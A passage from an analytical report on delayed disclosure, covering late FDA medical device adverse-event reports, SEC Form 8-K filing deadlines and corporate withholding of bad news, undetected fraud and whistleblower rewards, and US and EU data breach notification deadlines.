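The regulation already requires manufacturers to give the date they received the information. Everhart and his colleagues recommended that FDA also require it in the electronic submission. This looks like a very easy improvement. A company could still enter a false date in a form that rejects blank or impossible ones, but doing so in a federal filing is riskier for the company than leaving the field blank.

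### Three companies

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. Thirteen of the 88,448 devices accounted for more than half of them. If the three companies had sent every report on time, the share of dated reports that were late would have fallen from 16.0% to about 7.2%.

FDA could therefore eliminate more than half of the late reports by getting three companies to fix their complaint systems. Most of the other companies' reports met the 30-day deadline, which undermines the claim that it is too short. FDA's legal tools against device makers include product seizures, court orders, fines and criminal prosecution. Everhart and his colleagues wanted FDA to send warning letters and follow them up. They thought weak enforcement might lead manufacturers to believe that FDA would tolerate late reports.

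A BD spokesman told MedTech Dive that the company's reports in the study came from a review of 2 million service records dating back to 2018, which it conducted after an inspection in March 2020. He said the reports weren't delayed customer complaints and that BD had since improved its computer and quality systems.

The distinction doesn't affect the deadline, because the 30 days began when an employee wrote or read a service record that reasonably suggested a reportable malfunction. But it matters a good deal for interpreting the figures. BD accounts for about 151,000 late reports, which appear as late only because the company gave FDA the older dates. If BD had entered the date of its review instead, the reports would have appeared on time, and without the review they wouldn't be in the database at all.

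Everhart and his colleagues suggested that FDA or an outside organization publish a ranking of companies by late reports, to help doctors choose devices and to embarrass slow manufacturers. A ranking by raw counts would mostly put big companies and those that had just cleared a backlog of reports at the top. The idea seems sound if the list shows the share of each company's reports that were late or undated and marks the reports that followed an inspection.

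Inspections and follow-up need staff, and FDA's device center laid off about 180 people in February 2025, though it later reinstated some of them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ). Everhart told AHCJ that the cuts would probably fall hardest on staff who monitor devices already on sale. Manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review new devices, and some of them had been reinstated.

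### Reports that arrive with the recall

Late reports tended to come in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 of the late reports in the study, or 7%. Its manufacturer steadily sent other reports on time throughout the period, but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device.

A recall may prompt a company to search its old complaints and find some it should have reported. It also removes much of the reason for keeping quiet. In the models of disclosure, firms similarly release their own bad news after worse news has come out. Everhart thought manufacturers might be "sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". Whatever the cause, those 42,000 reports arrived too late to inform an earlier decision about recalling the monitor.

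In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. The company had received thousands of reports of problems before it told FDA, according to MedTech Dive's summary of an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. Those reports arrived between 2010 and 2021, according to *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, published by the Washington think tank CEPR.

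If the earliest of those reports concerned the foam, the delay was about 11 years under a rule that allows 30 days. That is an upper limit, since some early complaints may have been about other faults or too vague to suggest a cause. Thousands more followed, so a single misplaced report is unlikely to explain the delay.

The public learned about the foam from the recall, but journalists revealed how long the complaints had been coming in. Senators Dick Durbin and Richard Blumenthal then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate how FDA handles device recalls. No hospital or other outside party that reports under the device rule was involved in these events.

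When Philips announced its recall, the regulations already treated a company as aware of a problem as soon as any employee knew of it. This definition sets an early date from which to count the delay, and it would make a late report easier to prosecute. But FDA learns what an employee has seen only if someone reports it or an inspector opens the files, as happened at BD. A company that expects neither can ignore the awareness date, however early it is.

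### Reports that only FDA could read

For years, FDA itself kept many device reports from the public. The regulations allow it to exempt a manufacturer from the usual 30-day deadline and accept reports quarterly, twice a year or annually instead. A company that reports on that schedule isn't late.

Under a program called alternative summary reporting, companies sent FDA quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) says the program ran for decades and hid severe injuries from the public. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found from agency records that companies used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. FDA kept more than a million reports from about 15 years in a database that only the agency could open. People outside the agency could request details under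 the Freedom of Information Act, but an answer could take up to two years.

FDA had a reasonable case for summaries. A spokeswoman told KFF Health News that the program let the agency review events more efficiently without losing quality. Manufacturers sent about 3,600 first reports a day during the period that Everhart and his colleagues studied, and reading repeated accounts of a familiar fault may not be the best use of reviewers' time. Congress had similar concerns in 2007, when it passed a law to move malfunction reports for many lower-risk devices to quarterly summaries.

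FDA did not have to keep the summaries secret. Doctors and patients who searched MAUDE could not see how much was missing, and a device with an exemption could look safer than a competitor whose manufacturer reported every case. A quarterly schedule delayed reports to FDA by three months at most, but the delay in publishing them had no limit. FDA ended the program in 2019, citing public transparency.

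A study in *The BMJ* in November 2026 found that FDA had continued to accept summary reports afterward, under exemptions that it never made public, as Kenner reports. Their quality was poor. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use, and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" for the device problem. In 11%, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

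FDA also has a publicly announced program of quarterly summaries, which covers only malfunctions. According to Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries*, the program aims to reduce individual reports and paperwork while still giving FDA enough detail to monitor devices. Summary reporting is a defensible compromise if the summaries are public and the counts are accurate, but the hidden exemptions met neither condition.

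Real-time publication on FDA's new platform, which was due to replace MAUDE in May 2026, does little to shorten the wait for events reported in quarterly summaries. An event from the first week of a quarter is already nearly three months old when FDA receives the summary.

### Would punctual reports be enough?

Critics of the reporting system argue that MAUDE would be a poor way to find dangerous devices even if every report arrived on time. It is a passive surveillance system, so FDA waits for someone to notice a problem, connect it with a device and send a report. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2026), which used MAUDE to study a treatment for high blood pressure, lists the main weaknesses. Many events go unreported, publicity can prompt a burst of reports, and the reports don't establish what caused the harm. The database also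 doesn't record how many devices are in use.

That last gap can reverse a comparison between devices. Suppose one pump has 300 injury reports and another has 60, but hospitals use 100,000 of the first and 5,000 of the second. The first pump has five times as many reports, but its injury rate is 0.3%, a quarter of the second pump's 1.2%. Sending every report on the day of the injury wouldn't fix this, because the comparison also requires the number of pumps in use.

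Many reports also contain little to investigate. In one October 2026 count of device problems from openFDA, the FDA's public data service, the third most common entry was an adverse event with no identified device or use problem. It appeared 71,178 times.

Active surveillance starts from patients' records instead. A hospital records the unique identifier of each device it implants, which gives the model and can include the lot and serial number. Researchers then follow everyone with that model through later hospital visits and insurance claims, and compare their outcomes, such as how often they need a repeat operation, with those of patients who have a rival model. This doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the device first or on when the manufacturer became aware of a problem. An editorial published with the study by Everhart and his colleagues called this kind of monitoring essential and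 described MAUDE as a useful addition to it. Everhart also wanted device identifiers in health records and insurance claims.

Testing before approval won't remove the need to report failures afterward. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade later had serious recalls, and researchers found no consistent features that identified these devices in advance (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*).

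Still, individual reports can be more useful for devices than for drugs. A heart attack looks much the same whether or not Avandia caused it, but an engineer can take apart a failed pump and find the broken part. Manufacturers don't do this nearly often enough. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, only 37% of 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 listed the device as evaluated by the manufacturer.

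Health records would also omit many of the earliest warnings. About 65% of the reports that Everhart and his colleagues studied described malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths. If a pump stops and restarts before the patient is harmed, the fault may not appear in an insurance claim. The manufacturer may have the only useful record of it, in a service log or a returned part.

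## Finance: bad news, the four-day rule and whistleblowers

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must report important events to investors as well as to their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They do this by filing Form 8-K, usually within four business days of the event. The filing appears in a public online database within a business day, so investors don't face the extra wait that doctors and patients have faced for drug and device reports. In 2004 the SEC shortened the deadline to four business days and added to the list of events companies must report, so researchers can compare how companies behaved under the longer and shorter deadlines.

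### Events that start the clock

Form 8-K covers a fixed list of events, such as a bankruptcy, a large acquisition or a change of auditor. Before 2004, a company had five business days or 15 calendar days to file, depending on the event. It could leave many other developments until its next quarterly or annual report. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required companies to disclose material changes "on a rapid and current basis".

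The SEC (2004) responded with a single four-day deadline and eight new events, and companies had to comply from August 23, 2004. The new events included signing or ending a major contract, a large write-down of assets, and a finding that investors should no longer rely on accounts the company has already published. (The SEC later added serious cyber incidents.)

Most events on the list have an obvious date that someone outside the company also knows. A court knows when a company files for bankruptcy, and the other party to a contract knows when it was signed. The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to report the loss of an important customer, but dropped the idea because companies would find it hard to say which day they had lost one. This kept the start of the deadline clear, but it left out a kind of gradual bad news that companies can easily delay disclosing.

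Discovering that published accounts are wrong is the event most like finding a product defect. If the outside auditor gives notice that investors can't rely on the accounts, the four days start then. The auditor also writes a letter telling the SEC whether it agrees with the company's explanation. Without a notice from the auditor, the four days start when the company determines that the accounts are unreliable. The time its directors spend deciding doesn't count, just as the 200 days before the committee's decision didn't count in the earlier defect example.

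The SEC was also lenient about late reports of this event, because it worried that companies would have to judge very quickly whether some events were important enough to report. For seven of the items, including large write-downs and a company's own finding that its accounts are unreliable, failing to file an 8-K doesn't by itself count as securities fraud. This protection ends when the periodic report covering the event is due, and it doesn't cover false statements or a company that trades its own shares while keeping the event secret. The SEC can still punish the company for the filing violation.

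The quarterly report is therefore the backstop for a late 8-K, and in 2026 the SEC proposed to replace quarterly reports with semiannual ones. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) objects that investors would have fewer observations of each company and be slower to spot trends. The change could also lengthen the protection for late 8-Ks, which now lasts up to three months, for an event on the first day of a quarter, plus the time allowed for preparing the report. With semiannual reports, the three months would become six unless the SEC also changed the protection.

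For most other items on the form, a company that misses the deadline automatically loses access for 12 months to a simplified form for selling new shares or bonds. Nobody at the SEC has to open a case, which makes this penalty more believable than the FDA's fines for missing trial results. But it matters much less to a company that has no plans to raise money. The SEC exempted the same seven items because it thought the penalty could be out of proportion to one late filing. A company with an overdue report on one of those items only has to file it before using the simplified form.

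### Before and after 2004

*The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2008) examined about 125,000 filings from the first two full years of the new rule. It also summarized two smaller studies, Carter and Soo's study of filings from 1993 and Pinsker's study of the last three months of 2004. The SEC had counted filings under the old deadlines while preparing the reform.

| Source | Filings or events | Deadline at the time | Result |
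|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Soo, 1993 | 5,736 | 5 business or 15 calendar days | About 25% late |
| SEC, before the reform | About 68,000 | 5 business or 15 calendar days | 74% within four business days |
| Pinsker, late 2004 | 462 | 4 business days | 95% within four business days |
| Lerman and Livnat, 2005–2006 | About 125,000 | 4 business days | Nearly 95% within four business days |

The share of filings made within four business days rose from 74% to about 95% within months of the rule change. The share filed late fell from a quarter in 1993 to about one in twenty, even though companies had less time to file.

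Some of this improvement comes from the kinds of filings included in the later figures. About 30% of the filings in 2005 and 2006 reported a company's financial results. For these, the event date is the day the company announces the results, so the public already has the news when the filing period begins. If all of these filings were on time, about 7% of the others were late, compared with 5% of all filings.

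More than half of the filings also included events that were new to the form or much expanded. The database didn't reliably sort older filings by type of event, so Lerman and Livnat couldn't compare older and newer filings about the same types of event. Other rules had also changed. For example, senior executives now had to certify that their companies had procedures for getting important information to them. The event dates come from the companies, and the SEC acknowledged that it had not checked those dates in its own count.

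The timing of the filings is better evidence that the deadline matters. Companies made nearly a third of the mandatory filings on the last permitted day, so many were evidently using all the time they had. The SEC first proposed a limit of two business days, then settled on four after companies objected. A two-day limit would probably have brought some of those last-day filings forward, but more of them would have been late or contained mistakes. Bernstein, a critic whom Lerman and Livnat cite, expected even the four-day limit to lower the quality of reports, because lawyers need time to analyze a complicated deal and draft the notice. Trading volume was still 56% above normal around the filing date, so investors found the notices worth reading.

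Companies can sometimes choose when the event happens, too. They filed slightly faster after events that fell close to a quarterly or annual report, and Lerman and Livnat suspected that companies were scheduling events for just before the report was due. A board can easily do this with a vote to close a factory, since it decides when to meet.

The reform also increased disclosure. Companies filed 77,500 notices in the year before it and 111,600 in the year that ended in July 2006, according to Compliance Week. That increase of about 34,000, or 44%, was smaller than the 59,000 extra filings a year that the SEC had predicted. Share prices reflected news more efficiently after the reform, with the largest improvement at the companies whose mandatory disclosures had increased the most. A general improvement in markets would not easily explain that pattern.

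Less news also seems to have been left for the regular earnings announcement. Shares used to earn unusually high returns around those announcements, and *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* found that the average fell by 0.36 percentage points after 2004. The paper names the 8-K reform as a possible cause, but a simple comparison of two periods can't establish that.

### Bad news still comes later

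In the 1993 filings, more than 30% of the bad news missed the deadline, compared with about a quarter of all filings. The shorter deadline reduced lateness, but bad news was still more likely to be late. In late 2004, notices of directors' resignations were more likely to be late than notices of other events.

In *The Opportunistic Reporting of Material Events*, Segal and Segal (2012) measured the days from each event to its filing, using filings from 1996 to 2011 that were not about earnings. They found that companies took longer to report negative news. The difference in delay between good and bad news was smaller for companies with publicly traded shares than for companies that file with the SEC but have no traded shares, even though the traded companies have a share price to protect. Segal and Segal thought the risk of shareholder lawsuits pushed the traded companies to file sooner.

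The traded companies did try to make bad news less noticeable. They were more likely to file it after the market had closed, especially on the last trading day of the week, and to combine it with good news in the same filing. *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?*, the published version of the research, covers only 2005 to 2013, when the four-day limit applied, and again found that companies preferred to release negative news after hours.

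Segal and Segal found no sign that investors reacted less to bad news filed at a quiet time, so the tactic doesn't seem to have worked. Managers may keep using it because they never see how investors would have reacted to the same news at a busier time.

Some companies try to distract from bad news when they file it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (2022) describes a study of 49,652 filings unrelated to earnings. Companies with bad news to file were 7% more likely than others to issue a positive, unrelated press release at the same time. Even if the filing is on time, a busy journalist may write about the press release instead. The difference is modest, and some of those press releases would surely have gone out anyway.

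These tactics affect how quickly investors notice news that a company has already decided to file. Holding news back before any reporting rule applies can delay it much longer, and that delay is harder to measure because outsiders don't know what managers knew or when.

In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) looked for signs of withholding in share prices. Suppose a manager receives good and bad news in pieces, each worth 2% of the share price. The manager announces each good piece immediately, and the price rises by 2%. The manager holds the bad pieces until there are three, then announces them together, and the price falls by 6%. Bad announcements would then move the price three times as much as good ones, even though every piece of news was the same size.

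Kothari and his colleagues found larger price reactions to bad news than to good, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. But the larger reaction can have other causes. Bad news may be bigger when it comes, or investors may react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. The method also doesn't measure the delay in days or months.

Other researchers have disagreed about whether managers generally withhold bad news. Outsiders can't see what managers know, so Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used short interest as an indirect measure. Short interest is the amount of a company's stock that investors have borrowed and sold, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. If it is unusually high, the company's managers may well have bad news that they haven't announced. Bao and her colleagues found that companies with more unexplained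 short interest disclosed less bad news in their earnings forecasts and 8-K filings. This finding, reached by a different method, supports Kothari's conclusion, but only if short sellers are good at guessing what managers know.

A company may do best by disclosing a problem quickly, but its chief executive may delay for fear of being fired. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* describes research concluding that enough severance pay prevents this delay, though shareholders may object to paying an executive who has just announced a serious failure. Fining the company does little to reduce the executive's motive to wait, because the executive doesn't pay the fine.

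### Trading during the four days

During any permitted delay, people inside the company know something that investors don't. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) examines how insiders traded their own companies' shares between an event and the 8-K reporting it.

Insiders earned an average of 0.42% more per trade than expected, according to Mondaq's *New Study Released on the 8-K Trading Gap*. On unusual transactions, such as buying the company's shares on the open market, the figure was 1.63%, or $1,630 on a $100,000 purchase after a wait of a few days. Insiders who made such purchases were right more often than not about which way the 8-K filing would move the price, and the odds of this happening by chance were close to zero.

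Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information* notes that the study did not consider whether any of these trades were illegal. Some insiders may have been following trading plans made earlier, or may not have known about the event. But the averages are hard to explain if no insiders were using the information.

Jackson later became an SEC commissioner, and at a congressional hearing in 2019 he called for a law to close the gap. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to do so, according to Mondaq's *Bills Introduced to Address 8-K Trading Gap*. Banning insiders from trading until the company has filed would impose little burden, and it would remove one reason for using all four days. It wouldn't help an outside investor who buys shares on the second day at a price that doesn't reflect the news. Only a faster filing would, but that would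 leave the company less time to get the facts right.

### Frauds that stay hidden

A company that is still hiding a fraud has made no finding that its accounts are unreliable, so it has no 8-K to file about them, and its record can show no late filings. Measuring how much the filings miss requires an estimate of how many frauds remain undetected.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to do this. Andersen was one of the largest auditors in the United States until it collapsed in 2002, after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to hire new auditors. These auditors, along with regulators, investors and journalists, examined the companies much more closely than usual and could find frauds that had begun before the collapse.

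Suppose the same share of companies, F, was committing fraud among Andersen's former clients and among everyone else's. Let D be the chance that someone detects a fraud in normal times, and A the chance under the extra scrutiny. Then:

detected fraud at other companies = F × D

detected fraud at former Andersen clients = F × A

The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports three times as much detected fraud at the former Andersen companies. If fraud was as common at those companies as elsewhere, each fraud there was three times as likely to be detected as in normal times. Since the detection rate there can't be more than 100%, the normal rate can't be more than about 33%, and at least two frauds in three normally go undetected.

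If people normally detect fraud at about 3.3% of large listed companies, and these are a third of those committing it, then about 10% of large listed companies are committing fraud in a given year. Dyck and his colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at 7% to 14%.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. This assumption is easy to question because Andersen had audited Enron. If fraud had been one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients, the extra scrutiny would account for only a doubling of detected fraud. The detection rate could then be as high as 50%, and the estimated share of companies committing fraud would fall to about 6.7%. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because the new auditors probably missed some frauds. If they and everyone else caught only 80%, the normal detection rate would be about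 27% and the share of companies committing fraud 12.5%.

Even the more favorable of these calculations leaves half of all frauds undetected. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have come out a few years later and how many never would have, so it doesn't give an average delay. Any average would have to come from the known cases, which are a minority or at best about half of the total.

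### Who exposes fraud

An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part. Detection did not rely on investors, auditors and the SEC, even though watching for fraud is their job or in their interest.

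Access to information and financial incentives made people more likely to expose a fraud. Concern for reputation seemed to be a weak motive, except for journalists working on large cases. These findings make sense for employees, who often know about a fraud early but have a lot to lose by reporting it. Their employer may fire them, and others may not want to hire someone known for going to the authorities.

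Most of the evidence on whether rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from health care. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The government pays for much of health care, so employees in that industry can often use the law, while employees who see a company deceiving its shareholders usually can't. Employees exposed a larger share of the frauds in health care than in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, but it is hard to think of another difference that would so directly affect employees' willingness to come forward.

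Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If a whistleblower's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed to similar ones under state laws. Accounting fraud became less common at the newly exposed companies relative to the others.

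### Less fraud or faster disclosure?

Deterring fraud is very valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make people disclose fraud sooner. If a reward scheme discouraged half of all would-be fraudsters but didn't change how long the rest escaped notice, investors would suffer half as many frauds and the average delay would be the same. The average delay could even get longer, because executives who expect a colleague to report them within months have the most reason not to commit fraud. The remaining frauds would be the ones only one or two people know about, which can stay hidden longer.

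In theory, rewards should also shorten delay. They raise the weekly chance of outside exposure, and in the earlier example a higher chance brought failures out sooner even when the company still preferred to wait. The health care evidence supports the claim that rewards make exposure more likely, since employees who could earn one exposed a larger share of frauds. But it doesn't show whether those frauds came out sooner. To show that rewards shorten delay, researchers would need to compare similar frauds with and without a reward, using the dates when each fraud began, when the first tip came in and when investors found out.

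Berger and Lee's question is also hard to answer from known cases alone. A reward might deter some frauds and expose more of the rest, so the number of detected frauds could go up or down. If the number of frauds fell by a third while the share detected rose from one in three to one in two, the number of detected cases would stay the same, and the reward would seem to have had no effect to an outsider counting cases.

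Critics of rewards also worry that employees will go directly to the SEC without telling their employer. A company that could have fixed an honest mistake within a week might instead hear about it from an investigator a year later. To reduce this risk, the SEC treats an employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days as having reported on the earlier date, so telling the company first doesn't put the employee behind others who report in the meantime. In either case, investors can wait a long time to learn of the problem, because the SEC investigates in private.

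Another objection is that a whistleblower can gain by waiting. At the minimum rate of 10%, a whistleblower receives $200,000 from a $2 million penalty. If the fraud grows until the penalty is $10 million, the award rises to $1 million. The employee faces much the same choice as a company with a secret, weighing the gain from waiting another month against the chance that somebody else will report first. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. In a large company with many witnesses, the fear of reporting second may be enough to prompt an early report, but that fear is a weaker safeguard when only one employee knows about the fraud.

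## Data breaches: laws with and without a fixed deadline

When the SEC shortened its filing deadline in 2004, the change applied to every listed company at once, so researchers could not compare them with similar companies still on the old deadline. Data breach laws make such comparisons easier because they vary by state. Every US state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes their personal information, such as Social Security numbers or medical records, to someone with no right to see it. But the states passed these laws at different times, from California in 2003 to Alabama and South Dakota in 2018. Some laws set a limit in days, while others require only notice "without unreasonable delay".

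### Fifty-one laws

*Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), from the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, covers the laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia as of January 1, 2026.

| Limit for notifying victims | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 30 days | California, Colorado, Florida, New York, Washington |
| 45 days | Alabama, Arizona, Indiana, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Wisconsin |
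| 60 days | Connecticut, Delaware, Louisiana, South Dakota, Texas |
| No number | The other 30 states and the District of Columbia |

The division between the two groups is imprecise. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) lists a 45-day limit in Maryland and a 30-day limit in Maine, although the survey counts both states as having no numerical limit. The limits also start at different points. Washington's 30 days begin when the company discovers the breach, and Texas's 60 days begin when it determines that a breach occurred. Maine's 30 days begin only after the company has also identified the breach's scope, so a company that takes 100 days to do so could still meet the numerical limit by giving notice on day 130.

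States can also punish delay when the law sets no fixed deadline. Kaiser, a health insurer, paid $150,000 to settle claims that it had notified Californians too late (Breaux and Newman, *California AG Cracks Down on Timing of Data Breach Disclosures*, 2014). CoPilot, a company that helps doctors with insurance coverage, reached a $130,000 settlement with New York over late notice of a 2015 breach (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Tick Tock Tick Tock, When a Breach Occurs, You’re on the Clock!*, 2017). Some courts have treated a particular number of days as unreasonable on its face, so companies may have an informal deadline even where the law contains none. Yahng, an attorney, thinks this approach is a serious mistake.

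### From discovery to notice

Three studies measured how long companies took to give notice after discovering a breach. Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, read 445 letters sent to victims in 2014, taken from the websites of the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont. Only 272 gave a discovery date. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, used 2,123 reports from California, which had no fixed deadline at the time, but 30% of the reports lacked the necessary dates. The third study, by the research firm Audit Analytics, covered listed companies, and Dissent (2021) reported its main results in *Cyber Breach Disclosures Still Take More Than a Month*.

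| Study | Breaches | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisogni | Four states, 2014 | 38 days | 32.5 days |
| Xu and Nguyen | California, 2012–2020 | 62 days | 44 days |
| Audit Analytics, in Dissent | Listed companies, published 2021 | 53 days | 37 days |

The wait before discovery varied much more. In Xu and Nguyen's data, the median was 20 days but the average was 102, because some breaches went undetected for years. In the letters Bisogni studied, detection took an average of 158 days for hacking and 18 days for a lost or stolen device or file. Notifying victims then took another 39 days in both cases. For a breach with these delays, a 30-day limit on notification would save the victim nine days, which is 5% of the total wait after a hack and 16% after a loss. A notification deadline therefore shortens the wait by a larger share when companies discover the breach quickly.

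At the start of 2026, California replaced its vague standard with a limit of 30 days from the discovery of a breach. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which had supported the change, calculated that only 10% of 13,729 breaches across the country between 2020 and 2025 would have met the limit, but it counted from the date of the breach instead of its discovery. In Xu and Nguyen's data, at least a quarter of companies sent notice within 25 days of discovery, and in Bisogni's almost half did so within 30. Most companies would still have missed the new deadline, but far fewer than 90%.

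### Do deadlines make notices faster?

The consumer website Comparitech compared how quickly organizations in different states reported more than 2,600 breaches caused by ransomware, software that locks an organization's files until it pays. In the 17 states that Comparitech counted as having a deadline, organizations reported a breach an average of 3.9 months after the attack, compared with 4.2 months in the other states.

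The difference of about nine days may have nothing to do with deadlines. The averages include the time before discovery and are not adjusted for the kinds of organizations in each state. Health care organizations reported fastest of the four sectors studied, and a federal law gives them 60 days to report in every state. The five slowest states had no deadline, but neither did four of the five fastest.

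A better comparison is how long the same organization takes to notify victims in different states. Winant (2018), in *Are organizations compliant with data breach notification timeframes?*, reposted such an analysis of customers of Radar, a program for managing breaches. Most organizations took about as long in states with a fixed deadline as in states without one. Eleven percent were slower in states without a fixed deadline, but 16% were faster there. The article doesn't give the number of organizations or the delays in days, and companies that buy software to track their deadlines are probably better organized than most.

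Even a large, careful version of this comparison could miss the effect of a deadline. A company with customers in many states investigates a breach once and often sends everyone the same letter. About a third of Bisogni's letters went to more than one of his four states. If Colorado's 30-day limit makes a company write to all its customers by day 30, victims in states without a deadline also hear sooner, and the two groups of states will show the same delay even though the deadline shortened it.

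States also differ in which breaches organizations must report. Indiana requires them to notify its attorney general of every breach affecting a resident, while Washington requires this only for breaches affecting more than 500 residents. As a result, 7% of the breaches that Indiana publishes affected more than 500 residents, compared with 90% of Washington's, according to Avanzi and colleagues. A simple comparison of the two states would mostly compare small breaches with large ones, and companies take longer to disclose serious incidents. Bitsight (2022), a security ratings firm, reported an average time from discovery to disclosure of more than 70 days for incidents of moderate or higher severity and 34 days for minor ones.

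Comparing years doesn't solve the problem either. Avanzi and his colleagues found that delays grew longer across eight states during a period when several states added deadlines. But they had to measure from the breach to the report, because only Maine recorded discovery dates, and only for three years. The delays may have grown because hackers stayed hidden longer or because companies took longer to write to victims.

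In *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023) concluded from US notification letters that companies on average used all the time the law allowed. If so, a shorter limit should speed up notices, as the four-day limit seems to have done for 8-K filings. But the average could also be near the limit because legislators set the limit close to the time companies were already taking.

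Researchers have used the different starting dates of state laws to study whether notification laws reduce the number of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* compared the change in breaches at companies newly subject to a notification law with the change at companies that weren't, and found that the laws reduced breaches. Other research with a similar design found no decrease. None of these studies isolates the effect of a fixed deadline on the time from discovery to notice.

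The public records could support such a study. Eight states set new limits in 2018, and California did so in 2026, so researchers could compare notices from before and after each change. Including only businesses whose customers all live in one state would avoid the worst problem with the existing comparisons, which is that one state's deadline can affect notices sent in another. Bisogni thought that about 15% of his letters came from such local businesses, so the sample would be small.

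### Discovery dates that move

Any such study would still depend on companies reporting discovery dates honestly. In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) looked for signs of false dates. They examined how executives and other insiders traded their company's shares around the reported discovery dates of 250 serious incidents disclosed between 2010 and 2021. Unusually heavy selling just before the reported date would suggest that insiders already knew about the breach.

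Insider sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery and then returned to normal. Unbreached companies in the same industries didn't show the same increase. Extra sales accompanied about 24% of the incidents, and the sellers avoided a loss of 4.8% over the next 180 days. Some may have sold for unrelated reasons, and others may have heard of an unconfirmed suspicion. Still, the timing suggests that some companies knew of the breach earlier than they admitted.

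The signs of misreporting were more common when a company faced a disclosure deadline. Suppose a company discovers a breach on day 0, gives day 10 as the discovery date and writes to victims on day 40. It appears to meet a 30-day limit, and a researcher will record a delay of 30 days. A deadline can therefore shorten the measured delay without helping victims. Lin and She found less misreporting at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, so a deadline probably works better when someone can check the date.

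The public records give firmer support to the conclusion that mandatory reporting and publication bring more breaches to light. When Australia made reporting mandatory, notifications rose by 712% from the previous year's voluntary scheme, according to Avanzi and his colleagues. Bisogni's four states had about 15% of the US population, but their published letters covered 57% of the breaches publicly known nationwide in 2014. Some of those letters came from national companies, but a gap that large suggests that many breaches elsewhere never became public.

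### Three ways to start the clock

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organization must notify the national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An organization that takes longer must explain why. If the risk is high, it must also tell the victims without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed deadline for doing so.

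The organization must record every breach, including those it doesn't report, and regulators can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide revenue for failing to do so. Inspectors can compare these records with the date the organization reported becoming aware of a breach.

An organization can still learn of a breach late when it happens at a contractor. As Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues explain, a cloud storage company has to inform its client, which then informs the regulator and, if necessary, the victims. Victims are more likely to recognize the client's name, but the extra step takes time. Eight of the 20 largest breaches that US companies and agencies reported in 2025 happened at service providers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse.

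In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. The extra day would make little difference to someone whose data was stolen months before anyone noticed. The narrower reporting requirement is more worrying because a regulator that hears about a breach can now overrule a company that underestimated the risk and order it to tell the victims, which it couldn't do if that underestimate meant the company never had to report.

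Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor (Form 8-K, Item 1.05). The time a company spends deciding whether the incident is material doesn't count toward the deadline, as with decisions about whether its accounts are unreliable.

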